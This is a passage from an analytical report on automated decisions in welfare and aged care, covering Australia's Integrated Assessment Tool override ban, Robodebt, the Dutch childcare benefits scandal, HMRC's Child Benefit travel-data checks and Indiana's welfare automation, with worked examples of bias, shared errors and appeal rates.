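In Michigan, software generated the accusations and staff checked some of them. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) divides the work differently in its Targeted Case Review, which checks existing Universal Credit claims for incorrect payments. The department uses data to select claims that seem likely to be wrong. An official then asks the claimant for evidence, such as bank statements, and decides whether the payment is right.

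This gives reviewers fresh documents and a conversation with the claimant, both of which Michigan's investigators often lacked. It should therefore produce better decisions on the claims that reviewers examine. But reviewers have no say in who must produce the documents, and they never see the claims that the software did not select.

Even perfect reviewers cannot correct a bias in how software selects claims for review. In an invented example, two groups each have 10,000 claims, 500 of them wrong. The software selects 2,000 claims from the first group and 1,000 from the second, and a fifth of the selected claims in each group are wrong. Reviewers who make no mistakes find 400 errors in the first group and 200 in the second, but they also check 1,600 honest claimants in the first group and 800 in the second.

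The agency would then record twice as many errors in the first group, though the true rates are equal. If it trained its next model on those records, the model could learn to select the first group even more often. In the second group 300 errors would remain, compared with 100 in the first. Some of these could be underpayments, which leave claimants with less money than the law allows.

A random sample of claims, like the control group in DWP's checks on Universal Credit advances, would reveal the bias only if the agency compared the results for different groups. Outsiders can confirm the comparison only if the agency publishes it.

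### Conditions that help reviewers

The reviewers who did well nearly always had information that the software lacked or had misread. Staff in Allegheny County heard the call and could open the original records, and Colorado's teams knew the new allegation. Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving some information out of an algorithm can be useful, since it reminds staff that they are responsible for the rest. In contrast, London's officers had little beyond the two images the software used, and Michigan's investigators often had the same quarterly wage data as the computer.

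Time matters too, but team review uses a lot of it. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, so a team of five would use an hour of staff time per report. An agency can do this for a few thousand reports of child abuse, but hardly for every benefit payment. The score's benefits in Colorado came in the complicated cases, which suggests that agencies should concentrate their reviewers' time on those.

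Formal authority seems necessary but not enough. Allegheny staff used their authority even though they needed a supervisor's approval, while Polish staff had the power to change a profile and rarely did. Judges have more independence than any caseworker, and most of them used it badly. Authority helps when the person who holds it knows something useful and doesn't fear the consequences of acting on it.

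People also need to find out when they were wrong. A London officer who stopped the wrong person discovered it within minutes. A judge hears about a released defendant who commits a crime, but never learns whether a detained defendant would have behaved well, so judges may learn very little from experience about which detentions were unnecessary. Michigan's investigators could keep confirming false accusations without learning of their mistakes, because many claimants never appealed.

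No study has varied these conditions one at a time in a working agency, so their relative importance is uncertain. Michigan's experience also suggests that they help only case by case. An investigator with enough time, good records and full authority over a case could have cleared that claimant, but clearing the rest required someone with authority over the averaging rule.

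## Systems that staff are not allowed to override

The social workers, judges and investigators in the field studies could reject what the software produced, even if many rarely did. Since November 2025, the people who assess older Australians for home care have mostly lost that power. An assessor still interviews each applicant, and an official is still the legal decision-maker. But if the software assigns too little funding for ongoing care, neither can increase it.

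### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets funding

Australia's Support at Home programme subsidises services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that older people can stay out of residential care. An assessor enters the applicant's answers about mobility, cognition and other needs into a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The assessor also chooses which of the tool's 11 clinical tests suit the applicant's condition.

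Software then converts the answers into one of eight funding levels. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the software as a rules-based algorithm. According to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*, level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 A$78,106. Someone placed one level too low can lose about A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A separate algorithm determines how urgently the person needs help.

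The ideal way to write such rules is to assess many people, track the care they then receive, and check which amounts lead to good results. The article found no public evidence that the government had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need, and experts can disagree about that.

The article also warns that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound. If someone took three independent tests that were each right 95 percent of the time, all three would be right only about 86 percent of the time. The effect on funding is probably smaller than this suggests, because few people take every test and a small error in one might not change the level.

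### Why the government removed the override

The health department ran a three-month trial of the questionnaire from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a funding system on. Taylor Fry's review is among the internal papers in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

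Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside existing funding assessments in its first year. The firm said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding. Taylor Fry also took into account that a person might still make the final decision, but did not examine whether the software was good enough to replace that person.

The government removed the override anyway. Officials told a Senate hearing that it had decided to do so before the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Aged Care Guide reports that the government did so without consulting care providers or consumer advocates.

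The change took effect with the new programme on 1 November 2025. The updated manual still let assessors override the result to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but told them not to change anyone's level of ongoing home support, for example from 3 to 4. In law, an official called an assessment delegate decides the level, but the government's rules require the delegate to follow a method that relies on the algorithm. The delegate therefore has about as little choice as the Dutch grants officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal.

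The department's stated reason was "consistent and equitable outcomes for clients". It had reason to worry about consistency, because it pays outside organisations to carry out the assessments, under contracts worth A$1.5 billion over five years, and assessors with different employers could easily develop different habits.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026) accepts that the government designed the tool for consistency, but argues that it also rations care and limits spending. It can do both, because rules that apply equally to everyone can still be strict, and assessors who can't raise a person's level can't add to the government's costs.

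### What complaints can show

Hindustan Times reports that about 800 people asked for a review of their assessment, and that requests to the Older Persons Advocacy Network for information and help rose by 50 percent in three months. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

Aged Care Guide published the following outcomes while the Senate was considering a bill to restore the override.

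| Outcome of internal review | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 59 percent of the 224 decisions they ruled on. This share is high, but it can't be used as the tool's error rate because people who ask for a review usually have a reason to think their result is wrong. In an invented example, 100,000 people receive a level, 800 complain, and 59 percent of the complainants are right. With these same complaints, the overall error rate would be about 0.5 percent if nobody else had a wrong result and about 10.4 percent if a tenth of the others did.

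Complaints also tend to come from people who receive too little funding, since those who receive too much have little reason to object. Complaint records could therefore make the tool look too harsh even if it errs equally in both directions. But many people with too little funding never complain. The Inspector-General points out that a complaints process puts a heavy burden on people who are vulnerable or lack the confidence and support to use it. People with dementia are one example, and the tool may be especially likely to underestimate their needs.

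Even the affirmed decisions are hard to interpret. If reviewers must apply the same rules as the algorithm, affirming a decision may show only that the software correctly processed the recorded answers, and the person could still need more care than the rules allow.

Complaints are better evidence of where a fault lies. One well-documented case can prove that a rule produces an absurd result, and several similar cases can help an agency find the rule responsible. In June 2026, new rules gave people with motor neurone disease faster access to aged care, according to Aged Care Insite's *Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). A change like this helps everyone with the condition, including those who would never have complained.

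To estimate the error rate, the department would need clinicians to reassess a random sample of cases. If they disagreed with the algorithm in 10 percent of 500 cases, the rate across all cases would probably be between about 7 and 13 percent. Two clinicians would have to judge each case separately, because some of the disagreement would come from differences between clinicians rather than from the algorithm's errors.

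### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April 2026 into complaints about the aged care tool. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported that critics objected because he was not examining the tool itself.

Ombudsman Iain Anderson's 104-page report of 26 October went further than they had feared. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) says he found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, and that the law did not allow assessors to replace a result they considered clinically inappropriate. Anderson wrote that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He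 also said the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created.

Much of the report concerned secrecy. The department had not explained publicly how answers led to results, and Anderson called the tool a "technological black box". He found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. One was that agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, publish the business rules and algorithms, and offer a route to review. The other was that a body should monitor and audit such decisions.

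The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, shortly before the report came out. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use the information to reproduce an assessment.

To show that the tool had been properly tested, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which had informed changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why Aged Care Guide reported that the department never trialled the algorithm before its launch, while the department kept citing a trial of 22,000 people. The trial collected answers to the questions but did not test what would happen if the final algorithm set people's funding and nobody could correct it.

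The report is strong evidence that the department adopted the system without adequate explanation, consultation or safeguards. It is much weaker evidence of how many people have the wrong level of care, because the investigation did not check whether the algorithm's clinical results were right or how often they were wrong. Anderson could justify his main recommendation without an error rate, since any system of this size makes some errors and there should be a way to correct one that an assessor has noticed.

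The department has attributed some wrong results to assessors. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said it had "missed the point" by doing so, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Some errors no doubt begin with a wrong answer on the form, but assessors who cannot correct a result are in a worse position than the operators Elish described, who had controls to use, though their instruments were poor.

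### What the government and the Senate propose

The main one of Anderson's ten recommendations was a law to let assessment delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower escalation process for complex cases. The government has also ordered an independent review of both algorithms and expects to publish the review in the first half of 2027.

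The department and the Senate have put forward different ways for people to correct a result.

| Proposal | What it allows | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Editing function | Staff can edit an assessment after completing it | Department is adding it to the tool |
| Exceptional-circumstances route | Assessors can refer a result to the department | Expected in January 2027 |
| Senate bill | Assessors can change a result that their clinical judgement indicates is wrong | Passed by the Senate, then stalled |

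An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* said the editing function would be inefficient and would avoid the deeper questions about the tool. Editing should help when an assessor has entered a wrong answer. But if the answers are accurate and the rules still produce too little funding, the assessor can raise it only by entering something untrue.

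The exceptional-circumstances route would let department officials look beyond the rules, but they would usually know the applicant only from the file, while the assessor has spoken to the applicant. Depending on what counts as exceptional, someone with ordinary needs who is placed one level too low could lose thousands of dollars a year without qualifying. Anderson doubted that the procedure, which the government announced in July, would be enough, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*.

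Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced the Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill in June. HelloCare (2026) reports that the bill would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give everyone assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment. This right would help people whose results are already wrong only if they knew about it and asked for reassessment.

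Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the Senate passed the bill, although the governing Labor Party opposed it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own form of human oversight, and the opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee it. Labor later moved to shut down debate on the bill, according to Aged Care Insite.

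A Senate committee added to the pressure in November with an interim report on Support at Home. Its 19 recommendations included an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) also reported this recommendation on 26 November. The committee's support makes a change in the law more likely, but it does not show how often the algorithms are wrong.

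### Does consistency justify the ban?

The department's argument for consistency should be taken seriously, because letting staff override a system can make treatment less equal, as it did in Kentucky's bail decisions. In aged care, an applicant with a persistent daughter who knows the system might get a higher level than someone with the same needs who lives alone.

Cost also matters, because if the budget is fixed, an assessor who is generous to one applicant may lengthen the wait for others. HeadTopics reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June. But it also reports MP Rebekha Sharkie's claim that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, which the government blamed on providers' limited capacity. So a lack of money may not be why most of those people were waiting.

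A system can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose 100 people all need level 4. If an algorithm puts every one of them on level 3, it treats them identically and underfunds them all. If assessors decide instead, they might put 70 people on level 4, 15 on level 3 and 15 on level 5. People with the same needs would then get different amounts, but most would get the right one. Statisticians combine the two kinds of fault in one formula:

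average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The average error measures how far the results are too high or too low on average, and the variance measures how much the errors differ from person to person. The algorithm places everyone one level too low, so its total is 1 + 0 = 1. The assessors' errors cancel out on average, so their total is 0 + 0.3 = 0.3. Banning overrides reduces the variance that assessors add but does not correct the algorithm's average error.

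With a better algorithm, the ban would be the better choice. If the algorithm put 90 of the 100 people on the right level and the other ten one level too low, its total would be 0.1. Leaving every decision to these assessors would triple that. The choice depends on how accurate the algorithm is and how much assessors vary. The government banned the override without publishing evidence on either.

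Uniform rules can also produce unequal results. Suppose half of the 100 people need level 4 because they can't walk far and the other half because they have dementia. If the questionnaire measures mobility well but misses part of what dementia involves, the first group will get level 4 and the second level 3, even though their needs are equal. The errors always fall on the same group, whereas variation between assessors at least spreads them across both.

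Hindustan Times warns that the algorithm may underestimate cognitive, safety and complex needs. Taylor Fry found that assessors rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the 2023 trial, until the department reminded them to. This is a good reason to check the final algorithm's results for people with dementia against clinicians' judgements, though it doesn't prove that the algorithm underfunds them.

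The ban still leaves some differences between assessors, because they decide what to enter. One may record that a woman walks unaided, while another notices that she holds on to the furniture. UA.News reports that the department did not enforce the quality controls in its contracts or verify that every assessor had the required clinical qualifications. Some assessors may also adjust the answers until the software gives the level they think is right. This would override the software without leaving a record, which is worse for consistency than an override the department can see.

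The department could test consistency by having two assessors interview the same people separately and comparing the resulting levels. It could also allow overrides but limit favouritism by requiring written reasons, having a second clinician check a sample, and comparing how often each organisation raises or lowers levels. Like the staff in Allegheny County, aged care assessors may have information that the software lacks, but the department would still need to measure their error rate and the algorithm's.

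### Disability support in Australia and a grant in South Africa

Australia is extending automation to decisions that need more judgement. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, lets computers make "evaluative determinations". In ordinary usage, an evaluative decision requires weighing the circumstances, for example to decide whether a particular kind of help is reasonable for a particular person. Two officials with the same facts can reasonably reach different answers.

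Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that many people fear "robo-planning" in the NDIS, and that supporters of the approach, like those of the aged care tool, promise greater consistency. That promise is harder to assess here because, when a question has several reasonable answers, software is consistent only in that it always chooses the same one, and the need to save money may influence that choice. In August 2026, SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* reported that the Senate was expected to pass changes to the scheme that largely kept the cuts in the May budget, which forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years.

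People who are refused South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant cannot introduce new facts, even on appeal. The government created the grant during the COVID-19 pandemic as a small monthly payment for people with almost no income. People apply online, and software checks them against official databases and looks for money coming into their bank accounts. If more than R624 arrives in a month, the software treats the applicant as having enough to live on.

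Money in an applicant's account may be a loan, a single gift from a relative or cash held for someone else, rather than income. A clerk could settle the question by asking, but the regulations did not allow applicants to submit new evidence on appeal. The appeal body therefore had only the same bank records as the software, and an honest applicant had no way to explain them.

In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria ruled that the automated vetting and other parts of the regulations were invalid, in a case brought by the Institute for Economic Justice and the campaign group #PayTheGrants. The government applied for leave to appeal. Under South African law, such an application normally suspends the court's order, so the ruling does not by itself stop the agency from using the checks.

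## How one error reaches many people: evidence from inquiries and a natural experiment

South Africa's grant agency checks every applicant's bank account in the same way. If its software counts one person's loan as income, it will do the same for everyone who has borrowed a similar amount. This is a shared error, a fault in a rule, model or data source that causes the same mistake in every case it affects.

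### Scattered errors and shared errors

If caseworkers decide a million claims, and each claim has an independent 2 percent chance of a mistake, they will make about 20,000 mistakes. The total will nearly always fall between 19,600 and 20,400.

Now suppose software applies one rule to the same million claims, and there is a 2 percent chance that the rule is wrong. The average number of errors is still 20,000, but the software makes either no errors or a million. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is 140 for the caseworkers and 140,000 for the rule. An agency's ordinary complaints and appeals staff can handle 20,000 scattered mistakes, but not a million.

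Real agencies fall between these extremes. Caseworkers share manuals and training, so they make some of the same errors. A faulty rule usually harms only some of the people it covers, but a benefit program contains many rules. If it has 50, each with an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 64 percent.

Shared errors also have an advantage, because staff only have to find and stop them once. Correcting 20,000 scattered mistakes means finding 20,000 files. If a faulty rule affects 1 percent of claimants, such as those whose employers pay them every four weeks, someone who rechecks 300 random files against the law and the evidence has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one affected case. One change to the program then protects everyone else, but the damage grows every week until someone makes that change.

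### A wrong rule: income averaging in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began with pilots in 2015, moved online in September 2016 and based debts on averaged income until November 2019. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the overview chapter of that report.

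The Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefit with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online. If the person did not reply, gave an explanation the department rejected, or confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly across the fortnights of the employment period, much as Michigan's agency did with quarterly wages, and recalculated the benefit.

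The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. In an invented example, a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she earns nothing. She declares everything correctly. In this example, recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight before their benefit falls, and then lose 50 cents for each further dollar.

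- Her employer reports A$19,500 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, this is A$750 a fortnight.
- A$750 is A$600 above the allowance, so the software calculates that her benefit should have been A$300 lower in each fortnight.
- Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, this creates a debt of A$3,900.

She owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10 percent penalty, which would bring the demand to A$4,290.

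Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have cleared this woman if her employer had reported the exact dates of her job, but employers only had to report the financial year. People with irregular work, who are common among benefit recipients, were therefore the most exposed. An expert report for the Commission, which Austaxpolicy summarises, points to students in particular, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

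The department had used averaging before, but "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient", according to the Commission's report as quoted by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. Under Robodebt, the department proposed to examine 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. Once the online system was fully running, it sent 20,000 notices a week, about as many as the files officers had previously reviewed in a year.

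The projected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. The Commission doubted that the extra cases would bring in as much money as the government hoped, because earlier reviews had probably already recovered most of the overpayments for those years.

The department also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to disprove the averaged figure. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have compelled employers and banks to produce these documents itself. Staff who designed the letters left out the compliance division's telephone number to make people respond online.

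Many people never responded. The department wrote to former recipients at old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact. Others accidentally lost their chance to object. *Robodebt*, by the public policy scholar Moynihan, describes a web page that asked people to click "Next", with text at the bottom explaining that the click admitted the overpayment. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

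Adding a reviewer would not necessarily have prevented this. In 2015 the department's staff handled cases in a manual version of the scheme, and they too relied on the employer's figures when a recipient didn't respond. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four versions of the scheme, each with a different name. Officials repeatedly changed the process but kept the same rule for more than four years.

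The government had plenty of warning. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. Compliance officers reported problems in early 2016, and that December the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community services, explained to the minister how averaging produced wrong debts. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the start of 2017.

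One decision could have stopped the error then, but it would also have removed most of the expected savings. Moynihan reports that the government judged the scheme by the gross amount it saved. Averaging continued for almost three more years. Nearly 381,000 people eventually received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero.

### A harsh rule and a risk model: Dutch childcare benefits

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a decision could ruin a family even when the facts behind it were right. The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents pay the rest of the bill themselves. For years the authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share were entitled to nothing, so it reclaimed the entire allowance for the year. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted this reading of the law until October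 2019.

In an invented example, a family has a childcare bill of €12,000, receives an allowance of €10,000 and must pay the remaining €2,000, but can document only €1,700 of that. The missing €300 is 2.5 percent of the bill, so a proportional rule would reduce the allowance by 2.5 percent and reclaim €250. The all-or-nothing rule reclaims the full €10,000, which is 40 times as much.

Officials could not check every family and used a risk model to help decide which to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that scored applications for the risk of errors or fraud, with not having Dutch nationality counted as a sign of risk. Officials then examined the applications with the highest scores without being told why those scores were high.

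The model and the rule each increased the harm the other caused. Suppose two groches each contain 1,000 families with the same missing receipt, and the model leads officials to 400 families in one group and 100 in the other. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the first group has to repay €4 million and the second €1 million. Under the proportional rule, the selection would be just as discriminatory, but the groups would repay €100,000 and €25,000. A fair model with the all-or-nothing rule would have spread the ruinous demands evenly between the groups, but each family selected would still have owed €10,000.

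Officials caused some of the harm without a model. The Dutch National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families whose childcare allowance the authority had stopped because it suspected the childminding agency they used. Treating every client of one agency as a suspect also applied one error to many families.

The scandal led the government to resign in January 2021, a month after a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"). Moynihan compares the scandal with Robodebt and attributes it to problems with an algorithm, which is only partly right. The size of the debts came from a reading of the statute that clerks could have applied by hand, so an agency that audited only its risk model would have missed the larger cause.

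### Wrong data that passes between agencies

A correct rule will also produce wrong decisions if the data is wrong, and many agencies now use the same data. Dutch agencies must take basic facts such as a person's address from official registries. Rik Peeters and Arjan Widlak's study *The Digital Cage* (2018) describes how the design of the population registry can shut people out of public services that depend on it.

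Suppose a man moves out of a flat but the municipality's record still shows him there. The tax authority may treat him and the woman who still lives there as a couple and reduce her allowances, and another agency may reduce her benefit for the same reason. She can show both agencies that he has left, but neither can change the address, because the municipality keeps the record. Once the municipality corrects it, future decisions will use the right address, but each agency still has to find and reverse the decisions it based on the wrong one.

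When agencies share data, people don't have to give the same facts to every office, and a correction can spread as widely as an error. Agencies that use the Dutch registries are also supposed to report data they doubt, but an official who sees a clear entry in a government registry usually has no reason to doubt it.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a more recent and better measured example from the UK. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents generally have to live in the UK to receive it, but some don't report that they have moved abroad. To find them, HMRC asked the Home Office to check claimants against airline passenger records and identify those who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks.

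Both departments knew that the records had gaps. The records are based mainly on information that airlines send before departure, so they include people who cancelled. The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes a mother whose record showed a flight that she never checked in for, because she was in hospital with sepsis. The comparison also used only flights, so families who flew out and came back by ferry, or across the Irish land border, where there are no UK passport checks, seemed never to have returned. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* reports that a Belfast mother lost her benefit after flying from Belfast to Italy and returning through Dublin.

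In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked HMRC's payroll system and, before contacting anyone, dropped cases where they found evidence that the parent was still working in the UK. These staff were not available in time for the full launch in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary workers, decided that the payroll check was too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. A workshop of operational and policy staff made this change without a formal risk assessment. The period covered by the travel data also grew from one year to five. Nobody at HMRC had planned this, and nobody noticed it until after the launch.

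HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, and parents then had to prove that they lived in the UK. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions.

| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot | First launch |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Not eligible for the benefit | 54% | 38% |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 34% | 37% |
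| Removed by the payroll check | 13% | 22% |
| Not yet settled | 0% | 3% |

HMRC therefore stopped the payments of about 14,000 families who were eligible or whom the payroll check later cleared. The missing check explains only part of this. If HMRC had removed the same 5,327 cases at the start, 48 percent of the remaining families would still have been eligible, compared with 39 percent of those it suspended in the pilot. HMRC attributes the lower share of ineligible families to its later decision to let parents confirm their eligibility by telephone, which may have let some ineligible claims through. But HMRC also ended payments to people who did not respond, so its count of ineligible families may include some entitled families.

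HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated the 23,794 suspensions, because a member of staff approved each one. Those staff mostly had the same travel records as the computer, and the change to the process had removed the payroll evidence that could have contradicted those records. Their approvals did little to protect families whose travel records were wrong.

The case also shows the advantage of shared errors. By mid-September HMRC had opened only about 2,000 enquiries. It then opened as many as 5,240 a week, and by mid-October calls from parents and questions from members of parliament had revealed the problem. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, with more than 14,000 matches still waiting. It ran a simpler payroll check on all the open cases and had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. Robodebt continued for almost three years after a similar public outcry.

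HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 at 50 new cases a week. It put the payroll check back at the start of the process and added ferry and Channel Tunnel records. Parents now have a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments. This delay reduces the harm from errors that nobody has found yet, because a parent whose record is wrong for a new reason keeps receiving money while they explain.

### A changed process: welfare offices in Indiana

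A system can also deny people benefits when no rule or record is wrong. In 2006 the US state of Indiana signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM to automate much of the work of its welfare caseworkers. People were to apply and renew online or through call centres, with less help from a caseworker who knew them. The new process started in some counties in late 2007 and had reached 59 of the state's 92 counties when Indiana cancelled it two years later.

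This partial introduction created a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control produce groups they can compare. Economists used administrative records on nearly 3 million recipients to compare counties before and after the change. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute summarises their results.

The comparison between counties matters because a recession began just as the automation did, and recessions increase the number of people who need help. Suppose two counties each start with 10,000 people on food assistance. A year later, the county without automation has 12,000 and the automated county has 10,200. An official in the automated county would see a 2 percent rise and no sign of trouble. But if enrolment there would otherwise have grown as much as in the other county, automation left it 15 percent lower than it would have been.

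The economists found that enrolment in food assistance (SNAP) had fallen by that much one year after the new process arrived. Enrolment fell by 4 percent in Medicaid, which provides health insurance, and by 24 percent in TANF, which pays cash to poor families with children. TANF recipients had to renew more often and had fewer places to go for help, so they had more chances to lose their benefits. The likely causes of the declines were too little personal help, less tolerance for mistakes on forms, and overloaded call centres with delays and technical faults.

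These figures measure lost enrolment, and some of the people who dropped out may not have qualified, so the economists looked at who they were. Among new applicants, the extra effort discouraged mainly those who needed help least. Among people already receiving benefits, however, those who lost them at renewal tended to be the needier ones. The average for the whole programme hides this difference, since it shows only that the people who stayed were poorer and more often disabled than the original recipients.

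After the cancellation, Indiana brought back more local, face-to-face help and kept some of the technology, but the enrollment losses in SNAP and Medicaid persisted after IBM's system was gone. The economists have not established why. Some people may have found work or other support, and others may have decided after one refusal that applying again was pointless. Restoring caseworkers did not by itself bring back the people who had left, so a state that wanted them back would have had to seek them out.

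The estimates depend on the assumption that the automated counties would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others. Enrolment fell most in the counties that changed first and in those with high poverty, so fewer people might lose their benefits if the same software were used in a richer place or rolled out better. Even so, this is stronger evidence of the effects of automation than any inquiry can offer, because it includes an estimate of what would have happened without automation.

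### Why few appeals don't mean few errors

Agencies often take a low number of appeals or complaints as a sign that their decisions are sound. HMRC told the auditors that complaints about its Child Benefit checks had remained low. By April 2026 it had paid compensation to 51 people, about one for every 280 families whose payments it had wrongly stopped.

An appeal requires several steps, and people drop out at each one. Suppose an agency sends out 100,000 wrong debts. If 60 percent of the recipients read the letter, half of those suspect a mistake, and a tenth of those have the time and the records to appeal, 3,000 people will appeal. If 80 percent of them succeed, the appeals will correct 2,400 debts. The agency could truthfully report that 97 percent of recipients did not appeal, even though every debt was wrong.

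The actual share of robodebts that tribunals corrected was much smaller. *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a chapter in a book on AI and government, puts it at 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, and notes that this route served only people with the resources to pursue it. The chapter adds that tribunal members could make sense of the department's calculations, which were printouts full of acronyms, but most recipients could not. Those recipients therefore had little reason to think the calculations were wrong.

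A single appeal, like a single well-documented complaint about aged care, can still expose a faulty rule. If a tribunal finds that an annual total can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight, the same reasoning applies to everyone with an averaged debt. Moynihan mentions a series of cases in which tribunals questioned whether Robodebt was lawful. But a department can cancel the winner's debt and keep sending the same letter to everyone else. Gilman similarly criticizes American hearings, which were designed for individual disputes and can't deal with faults on the scale of an automated system.

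The Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote in a preface reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that the tribunal, the Ombudsman and other watchdogs had failed to present "any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance". Several of the 57 recommendations in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) are meant to give individual tribunal rulings wider effect. Under these recommendations, the department should bring cases that raise significant legal questions to senior officials, and the tribunal's successor should publish important first-level decisions on benefits so that lawyers for other claimants can use them.

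An agency can learn much more by rechecking people who have not complained. When HMRC ran the late payroll check on every open case, including those of parents who had never called, it found 5,327 families to pay again, about a hundred times the number that received compensation.

### What inquiries leave out

Inquiries are good at showing how a particular error happened. The Robodebt commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents. It relied heavily on emails and internal briefs because there was so little direct evidence of who decided what, according to its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Without the power to obtain this evidence, nobody outside the government would have learned that officials had left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal.

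But governments set up inquiries after scandals, so inquiries can't show how often automation goes wrong or which features make failure more likely. Suppose inquiries examine five failed systems and find that four had removed staff checks. If 80 percent of the systems that worked had also removed them, the finding would not be evidence that removing checks causes failure. The Robodebt documents show in detail how the loss of checks let wrong debts through, but they are better evidence about that scheme than about others.

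Some failures never become scandals because they are hard to see. A person in Indiana who gives up on a renewal form has no wrongful debt to show a journalist, and may believe they no longer qualify. A 4 percent fall in Medicaid enrolment would be almost impossible to notice in a waiting room or a complaints file, and it took a statistical study to find it.

Successful systems also attract little attention and don't prompt royal commissions. Moynihan criticises Robodebt harshly but praises the automatic renewal of Medicaid, in which a state uses data it already has to keep eligible people insured without a new form. *The Automated Welfare State* credits the early computerisation of Australian benefits with making the system much more efficient and protecting people from the worst errors as the agency lost experienced staff.

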